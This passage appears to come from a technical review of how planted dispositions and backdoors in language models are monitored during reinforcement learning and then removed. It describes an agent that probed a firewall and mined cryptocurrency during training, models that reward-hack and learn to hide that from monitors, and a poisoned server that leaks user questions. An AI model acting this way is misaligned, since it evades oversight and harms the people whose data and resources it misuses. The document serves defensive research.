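Correct methods and clear formatting normally have a positive gap too, and reinforcement learning would not work if they didn't. The gap can help the defender decide which features to examine first, but it isn't evidence that someone planted them.

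### How much harm comes first

The harm done before an alarm depends on the behaviour. If the model sends data to an outsider, the harm begins with the first call. In the straight-line example, the model makes about nine calls before the alarm. Without an alarm, the behaviour would continue at nearly 100% from step 300 to step 600, exposing about 4,800 questions, counting repeats, at 16 prompts per step. The alarm prevents almost all of this exposure, but only a block on outside connections would have prevented the first nine calls.

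A change in the weights builds up more slowly. In the 3D-printer experiment, Bambu Lab overtook Creality around step 220 and kept gaining until about step 380. The recommendations entered training only through server calls, so an alarm early in the climb would probably have come before most of the shift. An alarm based on brand mentions might have come later, because the developer tested those on a separate set of 103 questions. Even after an early alarm, the developer still has to remove or block the seed in the checkpoint.

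### A firewall alert at Alibaba

Lai and colleagues cite a real case in which developers were monitoring the wrong records. Alibaba was training ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step computer tasks, when the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times and across several runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. In one case, the model had opened a connection that could let an outside machine get past the firewall. It had also diverted some of the training hardware to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was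 requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

Nobody has suggested that an outsider planted this behaviour. The developers attribute it to reinforcement learning but don't show that it earned more reward. Because it came and went, a cumulative sum might have stayed below its threshold. A fixed rule is better for events that should never happen, since a single connection to an unlisted address justifies stopping a rollout.

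The firewall was also independent of the training team, so it didn't rely on anyone predicting what the model would do. But it could not identify which rollout was responsible, so the developers had to work that out from the timestamps. Storing each destination with its rollout would have saved that step.

### The goblins

A firewall cannot detect a change in the topics a model tends to bring up. OpenAI discovered such a change gradually over several model releases and published an account of it in April 2026.

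After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

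The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the rewards. Codex compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task controls for the possibility that tasks calling for fantasy creatures are also easier to score well on.

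The percentage is less conclusive than it sounds. A word with no effect on reward would appear to raise it in about half of the datasets by chance, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that could produce this percentage is 21, with higher reward for the word in 16 of them. A neutral word would do at least that well about 1.3% of the time, so the result would be good evidence of an effect for one word that staff already suspected. But in a search over 100,000 neutral features, about 1,300 would pass the same test.

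The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature mentions rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit probably spread partly because developers had put some rollouts into later SFT data, which made the model more likely to produce the same words in the next round. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

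OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

The goblin habit is a useful comparison for a planted preference, although nobody planted it. It was small and looked harmless, but it earned slightly more reward, grew gradually and spread to settings where nothing rewarded it. Finding the cause took OpenAI months, even with full access to the model, its rewards and its training data. The reward audit worked because OpenAI had kept the rollouts. But it could begin only after someone had noticed the word "goblin", and a mild preference for a company would be harder to notice.

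Lai and colleagues write that the reward signal went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention. OpenAI says its staff were already counting the words in November, so the delay came both from failing to see the increase and from judging it unimportant.

### Monitors of internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal behaviour that its words and tool calls don't make obvious. The strongest recent result comes from *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026). Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor before reinforcement learning began. They had one model write examples of a programmer exploiting a flaw in automatic tests, considering the exploit but rejecting it, or solving the problem honestly. They fed these examples through GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that almost never cheated, and trained the monitor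 on the model's internal activity while it processed the text.

They applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that cheated often after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Given one token from a cheating passage and one from an honest passage, the monitor scored the cheating token higher 99.5% of the time. Of 553 responses, it flagged all those whose final code cheated, plus 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so those flags were arguably useful warnings.

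This monitor needs no examples from a model that already misbehaves, so it suits a defender facing a dormant seed. But the researchers knew which exploits to describe, and a defender who had not thought of an outside server or a printer brand could not have written the examples. The test also covered only one model and one type of misbehaviour.

Other monitors need examples of reward hacking to train on. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor on the internal activations of two fine-tuned versions of a model, one clean and one trained only on examples of reward hacking. They then tested it on versions trained on a mixture of clean and reward-hacking examples. When 5% of the examples showed reward hacking, the monitor's F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments, were 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91 on three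 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The signal tended to appear early in the Llama model's reasoning and late in the Qwen model's, so a monitor that reads only the first few tokens would fail on some models. The models had learned to reward hack through fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test the monitor during a reinforcement learning run.

Training can also make a monitor out of date. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on two models, updated the models and tested the same monitors again. The score was how often a monitor ranked a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across different kinds of fine-tuning, the score fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests. Storing the weights less precisely, without further training, caused such a drop in at most about 3% of tests. Monitors for private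 information were the most fragile, and monitors for refusals were the least.

Duan did not test reinforcement learning, so the results don't contradict those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, whose monitor still worked after 360 steps of it. But Duan's results do mean that a developer can't assume a monitor still works because it worked at the start. A developer can check by running the same labelled texts through each new checkpoint and seeing whether the monitor still gives the right answers. In Duan's tests, adjusting for the shift in internal activity repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any new labels.

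A developer also has to be careful about using the monitor's score in training. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the model directly for high scores, and by step 720 the monitor no longer detected known examples of cheating. When they used the monitor to adjust rewards instead, it still detected nearly all of the examples. A monitor that is not used in training avoids this problem.

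### What monitoring misses

**Triggers absent from the training prompts.** If no training prompt contains the trigger, no rollout will show the behaviour for a monitor to count. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that survived reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, where a monitor would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

A rare trigger causes a similar problem. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model shows the planted behaviour every time, the overall rate is 0.1%, below the normal rate in the example alarm. Measuring the rate separately for each type of prompt would expose the behaviour only if the defender happened to group the triggered prompts together.

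The example alarm can miss slow drift because it is tuned to catch a rise from 0.2% to 2%. A habit that doubled to 0.4% and stayed there would set it off in fewer than one in five 600-step runs. Comparing each batch with the previous one would be even worse, because each small increase would become part of the baseline. The defender should instead compare with the starting checkpoint and, across several releases, with an older model, since each release after GPT-5.1 might have looked only slightly stranger than the last.

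A word count covers only the words chosen for it, so counting "goblin" would have missed mentions of pigeons. A diffuse preference may have no single word or command to count, since the model can favour a company by praising it, leaving out a rival's strengths or choosing which facts to mention first. A language model could score each rollout for favouritism towards a list of companies, but its errors would have to be rare and stable enough for a small real change to be detectable. None of these studies tests a monitor while reinforcement learning amplifies a seed that is both untriggered and diffuse.

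## Removing or blocking a planted disposition

Stopping a training run after an alarm leaves the planted disposition in the checkpoint. The defender can remove the poisoned documents from the data and retrain, try to erase the behaviour from the existing model's weights, or remove the reward that would strengthen it. These approaches require different knowledge.

| Approach | Must the defender know the trigger? | The behaviour? | The documents? |
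|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the poison | No | No | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | No | No | No, but they must know when the poison entered |
| Unlearn particular documents | No | No | Yes, at least a representative sample |
| Train or prune the weights against a backdoor | No | Often, in rough terms | No |
| Change the reward or the training environment | No | Usually | No |

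None of these methods strictly requires knowing the trigger, which matters because scanners often fail to recover it. However, most of the evidence comes from backdoors whose triggers the researchers knew, because removal is easiest to measure when the trigger is known.

### Retraining and going back

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of every document the developer leaves out. For K2-Horizon's largest model, that would mean repeating about 17 trillion tokens of training before SFT or reinforcement learning could begin. If the poison is in the SFT data, the developer can return to the base model and repeat only the later stages, which takes far less compute.

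Retraining works only if the list of poisoned documents is nearly complete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images for a classifier and told the developer about only some of them. Even when the developer knew of 80%, retraining without those images did not remove the damage, because the rest caused it again. The same could happen with text. If an attacker placed 5,000 documents in a corpus and the developer found 80% of them, the remaining 1,000 would be four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

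Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps if the model had not yet learned the planted disposition. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first appears, on average, 0.4% of the way through, so almost every saved checkpoint has been trained on at least one. But a checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on only about 100, which was too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. A developer who had identified the documents could remove the other 150 and repeat the last 60% of the run from that checkpoint. This relies on a threshold measured for one simple trigger, and nobody knows how many documents would be safe for a tendency that needs no trigger.

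### Unlearning particular documents

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result as retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common version, gradient ascent, raises the model's prediction error on the poisoned examples while keeping it low on clean ones.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, an advantage a real defender would rarely have. No method was effective against all four kinds of poisoning, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another. They conclude that unlearning currently offers little benefit over retraining.

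Selective Synaptic Dampening did work with an incomplete list. It finds the weights that matter most to the known poisoned examples and weakens them. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed a simple image backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. It can beat retraining because the unidentified examples depend on the same weights. But it failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two similar categories, and it noticeably lowered overall accuracy when it removed the backdoor. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% with a version less sensitive to outliers.

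A diffuse seed would be harder to remove this way. Its documents may have little in common beyond their effect, and because there are thousands of them and they look ordinary, the weights that matter for them probably also matter for ordinary text.

### *Sleeper Agents* and the limits of safety training

More safety training can fail to remove a planted disposition when the documents are unknown. The standard evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Lai and colleagues, the backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor.

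Without the trigger, such a model already responds well during training, so ordinary safety training has little to correct.

Later researchers got around the missing trigger by changing the model's internal activity directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start with prompts that each have a good answer *y* and a bad answer *ỹ*. For each prompt, the training program searches for a small change δ to the activity in several layers that makes the bad answer as likely as possible:

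δ* = argmin L(h + δ, ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *h* is the model's normal activity, L is its prediction error and ε limits the size of the change. The program then holds δ* in place and trains the weights to give the good answer despite it. δ* stands in for whatever the unknown trigger does inside the model.

The tests covered five backdoors with keyword triggers such as "SpyL4bb", each of which made a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured safety with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, instead of reporting attack success rates. With the "SpyL4bb" trigger, the average score was −6.95 before either repair, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the latent version. For the trigger whose effect was hardest to remove, the three scores were −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00. Both repaired models scored about 3.9 without a trigger, so the triggers still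 had some effect. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the latent version scored less than one percentage point lower than ordinary preference training.

The defender needs examples of the bad behaviour, but they can be approximate. The researchers used a separate collection of harmful text instead of the backdoored models' own output. Examples of harmful answers are easy to find, but a defender who has not guessed that a model favours one printer company would have no suitable examples to use for *ỹ*.

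### Cutting out part of the network

Pruning disables the parts of a network that carry the planted behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, begin from the observation that a backdoored model's activity on a harmful request with the trigger resembles its activity on a harmless request. Their method, DeCNIP, has three steps:

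1. It searches for tokens that, when added to harmful requests, make the model process them like harmless ones.
2. It uses these tokens to find the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor.
3. It disables those neurons, about 0.1% of the total.

Across six open models, this reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on general benchmarks. In preliminary tests, triggers worked on between 18% and 70% of harmful requests. A 95% relative reduction from 70% would leave 3.5%.

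In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues instead disable attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Disabling about 3% of them cut attack success by more than 90%.

Both methods rely on the backdoor occupying a small part of the network that the model can do without. The first step of DeCNIP also relies on the backdoor making the model comply with harmful requests. A habit of calling an outside server probably uses the same parts of the network as any other tool call, so pruning them could damage the model's legitimate use of tools.

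### Overwriting a backdoor nobody has found

Locphylax requires no knowledge of the trigger, the behaviour or the documents, only some clean training data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, noticed that when they added backdoors of their own to a compromised model, its internal activity on the old and new triggers became similar in the last layer. They use this in three steps:

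1. The defender trains the model to give a harmless fixed reply to two triggers that the defender chose, while continuing to train on clean examples.
2. During the same training, an extra term in the loss pulls the model's representations of the two triggers together. The unknown backdoor tends to join them and produce the same harmless reply.
3. The defender fine-tunes the model to answer normally when their own triggers are present. Because the unknown backdoor now shares that response, it tends to disappear too.

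The table shows attack success before and after for backdoors that the researchers planted through SFT on a sentiment classification task.

| Hidden trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 90.2% → 0.6% | 88.4% → 7.5% | 98.0% → 8.3% |
| A phrase | 96.6% → 9.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| A paragraph | 100% → 7.8% | 94.5% → 1.3% | 100% → 5.0% |

After Locphylax, the backdoors worked 4.41% of the time on average, and average task accuracy did not fall on any of the models. The phrase trigger came from *Sleeper Agents*. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, it still worked 23% of the time on Mistral, 85% on Qwen and 100% on Llama, which largely matches the earlier finding that backdoors can survive SFT. Locphylax did much better, but the planted behaviour was much simpler than in *Sleeper Agents*. In the researchers' main example, the model only added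 a word at the start of its answer. They also tested a backdoor that made the model refuse a harmful request and then comply. Locphylax reduced its success rate to zero on two models, but with only 26 test prompts, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

Lin and colleagues measured the original triggers directly, so *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in saying that nobody has validated the assumption that old backdoors vanish along with the added ones. The assumption could still fail for other kinds of backdoor. BackFlush works in a similar way. The defender trains the model on some unrelated extra data, then makes it unlearn that data by rotating the vectors that represent its tokens. Rachapudi and colleagues report attack success of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99% with triggers that included typos, repeated words and phrases. Gradient ascent also removed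 the backdoors but destroyed the watermark that identified the model's owner. The initial test for whether a model has a backdoor still needs a clean model for comparison.

All these methods break the connection between a trigger and a response. A tendency that doesn't depend on a trigger has no separate group of triggered inputs for merging, pruning or overwriting to target, and none of the experiments includes such a tendency.

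Even a low attack success rate may be too high if reinforcement learning follows. The 4.41% rate that remained after Locphylax is 22 times the highest starting rate in Lai and colleagues' main experiments. On prompts with the trigger, about one in six groups of four rollouts would contain the behaviour, so training would have many examples to reinforce if the behaviour earns reward.

### Cutting off the outside server

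The server-calling habit grew because the server returned correct answers. Blocking outside connections removes that advantage. In Lai and colleagues' setup, a call that received no reply within 30 seconds timed out, and the episode continued as if the model had made no call. The developer does not have to know about the server in advance, because a list of permitted addresses blocks all others.

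Blocking the server doesn't necessarily remove the model's habit of calling it. If a failed call makes the model get a question wrong, training will discourage the call only when another rollout in the group gets the question right. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero, so training has no effect on the habit. Training also won't discourage the call if the model recovers and answers as well as it would have without it, because the call didn't lower the reward.

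Training also has few chances to suppress a rare habit. If it cut a 0.2% rate by a quarter to a half, as it did with the rare switch in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle game, the rate would still be 0.1% to 0.15%. A deployed model with internet access that handled a million requests a day would then try to forward at least 1,000 of them. A later training run with an open network could also amplify the habit again.

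If an agent needs the internet to do its tasks, its developer could train it on unpublished questions so that a server could not look up the answers. This would weaken the attack less than it seems, because Lai and colleagues' server passed unfamiliar questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored higher than either model being trained.

Training a model to refuse suspicious content can keep it from learning a planted preference. When the server's reply told Claude Haiku 4.5 to repeat a recommendation for Bambu Lab, it answered, "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab," so it did not learn the brand preference that Qwen did. But it still made the outside calls, each of which sent the user's question to the attacker. Haiku recognised an advertisement in the reply but did not treat the request as suspicious. Lai and colleagues caution that a model might still learn a planted bias outside the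 categories it has learned to refuse.

### Correcting the reward or penalising the behaviour

When a faulty reward drives the growth, the developer can correct that reward, as OpenAI did with the one behind its goblins. In the server case, rewarding correct answers was appropriate, so the developer has to add a rule about how the model obtains them.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the model is right a fraction *a* of the time without help, and every server call costs a penalty *p*. Calling the server then earns 1 − p, and it loses to answering unaided when

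p > 1 − a

If unaided accuracy is 44%, a penalty of 0.56 is enough on average. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and unaided accuracy may be zero on some questions, so the penalty has to exceed 1 to discourage calls on every question. It also has to apply to every call, which is realistic for a command that appears in a log but much harder for a behaviour that another model has to recognise.

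*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties in a coding task where Qwen3-4B could earn full marks by bypassing the tests. Cheating earned 3.5, and a flagged response lost 3. An honest attempt earned 0.5, plus 3 if it succeeded, which happened about 35% of the time. If a monitor caught 90% of cheating and wrongly flagged a random 10% of honest attempts, cheating would earn an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and an honest attempt would earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Training should therefore favor honest attempts, and simulated monitors with random errors did suppress cheating fairly well.

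Real monitors with similar accuracy did much worse, and most runs still ended in cheating. Their errors followed patterns, and training rewarded whatever the monitors missed. A penalty can therefore teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it. Discarding flagged rollouts puts less pressure on the model to hide the behaviour. When monitors tracked internal activity, discarding prevented the model from shifting that activity to avoid detection, although some cheating continued.

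Training on easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all the runs on hard problems but in only 60% of the runs on easy ones, where it also started about 70 steps later. This fits how GRPO works, since a shortcut gets its largest advantage where honest attempts fail. A developer who suspects a planted disposition could start with problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

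Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented cheating without reducing performance, although a stronger language-model judge came close in a test with medical questions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports more favourable results for penalties. With another model, increasing the penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training task, and from 14% to 3% on another. In all these experiments, cheating arose during training without a planted seed.

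### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before deployment. The aim is for the model to learn to behave this way only when told to. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of this method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

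*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect as "explaining away". Let A be the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of a response before training:

A = log π(y | x, instruction) − log π(y | x)

The more an instruction alone raises the log-probability of a behaviour, the less training has to change the weights to produce it. Suppose the reward favours a model that shows the behaviour 98% of the time, and the model starts at 0.2%. Training has to raise the log-probability by ln(0.98 / 0.002), or about 6.2. If the instruction raises the starting rate to 50%, training has to add only ln(0.98 / 0.5), or about 0.67. If the instruction raises it only to 0.4%, training still has to add about 5.5, so the instruction gives little protection.

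The instruction therefore has to bring out the behaviour, so the defender must know what the behaviour is. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to bring it out, possibly because the model refused harmful requests.

Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, the method nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, but it preserved less of the model's real ability than penalties did. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports only partial protection against reward hacking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that teaches the model a special token before reinforcement learning. The unwanted behaviour was giving dangerous advice, and the token worked about as well as an ordinary instruction.

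Inoculation can also turn an untriggered tendency into a backdoor. The behaviour may remain tied to features of the training prompt, and sentences that resemble the instruction can bring it back even when they mean the opposite. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing in clean examples without the instruction, which reduces the range of prompts that trigger the behaviour. It also describes a case in which inoculating a model against playfulness made it learn less empathy.

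Inoculation suits the planted brand preference better than the server calls, because an instruction to call the server would send the training questions to the attacker. If the developer blocked the connection first, the calls would earn no reward and inoculation would be unnecessary.

### Outweighing a diffuse tendency

When thousands of documents each contribute a little to a planted disposition, the developer may be unable to find them but could add data that encourages the opposite behavior. The strongest support for this approach comes from the alignment pretraining experiments, where stories about well-behaved AI greatly reduced the models' bad choices. The developer has to know the direction of the tendency but not which documents caused it.

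Another possible defense is to dilute the poison with neutral data, but dilution strengthened the poison in *Homeopathic Learning* and did little against Souly and colleagues' triggered backdoor. It might work if the effect depends on the poison's share of the data. For example, adding 15,000 clean examples to a 5,000-example fine-tuning set that is 40% poisoned would reduce the poison's share to 10%.

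Opposing data can fail too. In Gisler and colleagues' experiments, student models favored dolphins more after training on sentences that insulted dolphins, so text with the opposite meaning may not cancel a signal that doesn't depend on meaning. Opposing data can also create a bias in the other direction. Qwen sometimes mentioned Bambu Lab even before reinforcement learning, so training it never to do so would have planted a new bias against the company.

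*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the weights. It trains a clean model on less than 10% of the original training examples and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. It also adds neutral background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Across five models and eight attacks, Lethe reduced attack success by up to 98%. Some of these attacks are called "triggerless", but a topic or writing style acts as their trigger. The method needs a clean starting model. If the planted disposition came from pretraining, the new model would share it, and merging the two would leave it in place.

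### Checking that it is gone

The natural first test of a repair is to try the known trigger again. If the planted behaviour doesn't appear, the repair may have removed it or only taught the model to ignore that string. The test does little to distinguish these cases because the same result is expected in both.

The trigger may also work in forms that the defender did not try. In one of Li and colleagues' backdoored models, the trigger succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful requests when it came first and on 9 of 50 when it came last. Words that the researchers had not used to plant the backdoors also set them off. A defender should therefore test variations of the trigger in several positions. An attacker may also have planted a second, unrelated trigger.

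A better test of a removal method uses backdoors whose triggers are unknown to the people applying it. One team can plant several harmless backdoors in a copy of the checkpoint, a second team can apply the method, and the first team can then measure what is left. This shows how well the method works on backdoors like the planted ones, but the attacker's may be different.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer a similar check for unlearning. Before training, the developer adds a small amount of random noise ξ to some examples and keeps a record of it. After unlearning those examples, the developer computes

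I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

for each one, where *g* describes how the model's error changes with the input and ε is the size of the noise. If the model has truly forgotten the noise, these values average zero. A positive average means that traces remain, even if the model appears normal in every other test. The check needs only one training run, but it covers only examples that the developer marked beforehand.

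Retraining a model on a few examples of a behaviour can reveal whether that behaviour is gone or only suppressed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained up to 20 times on the same two examples, using models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance in models unlearned with ordinary methods and 60% in those unlearned with latent adversarial training. A similar test for a planted disposition would compare the repaired model with one that never had it, since any model can learn a behaviour from examples. If the repaired model learns it faster, some of the disposition probably remains.

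The most relevant test for a planted disposition that could strengthen during reinforcement learning is to train a copy of the repaired checkpoint in a closed environment, where the developer's own server replaces the attacker's and returns correct answers. If calls to the server increase in the repaired model but not in a clean model trained under the same conditions, the repair has failed. None of these studies tried this. It would require part of a training run, but it could expose a habit too rare to find by sampling.

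Repair of an untriggered preference succeeds when the model shows the preference as often as a comparable clean model does, even if that rate is above zero. The developer should also test subjects far from the suspected one, in case the repair has moved the preference elsewhere or created a new one.
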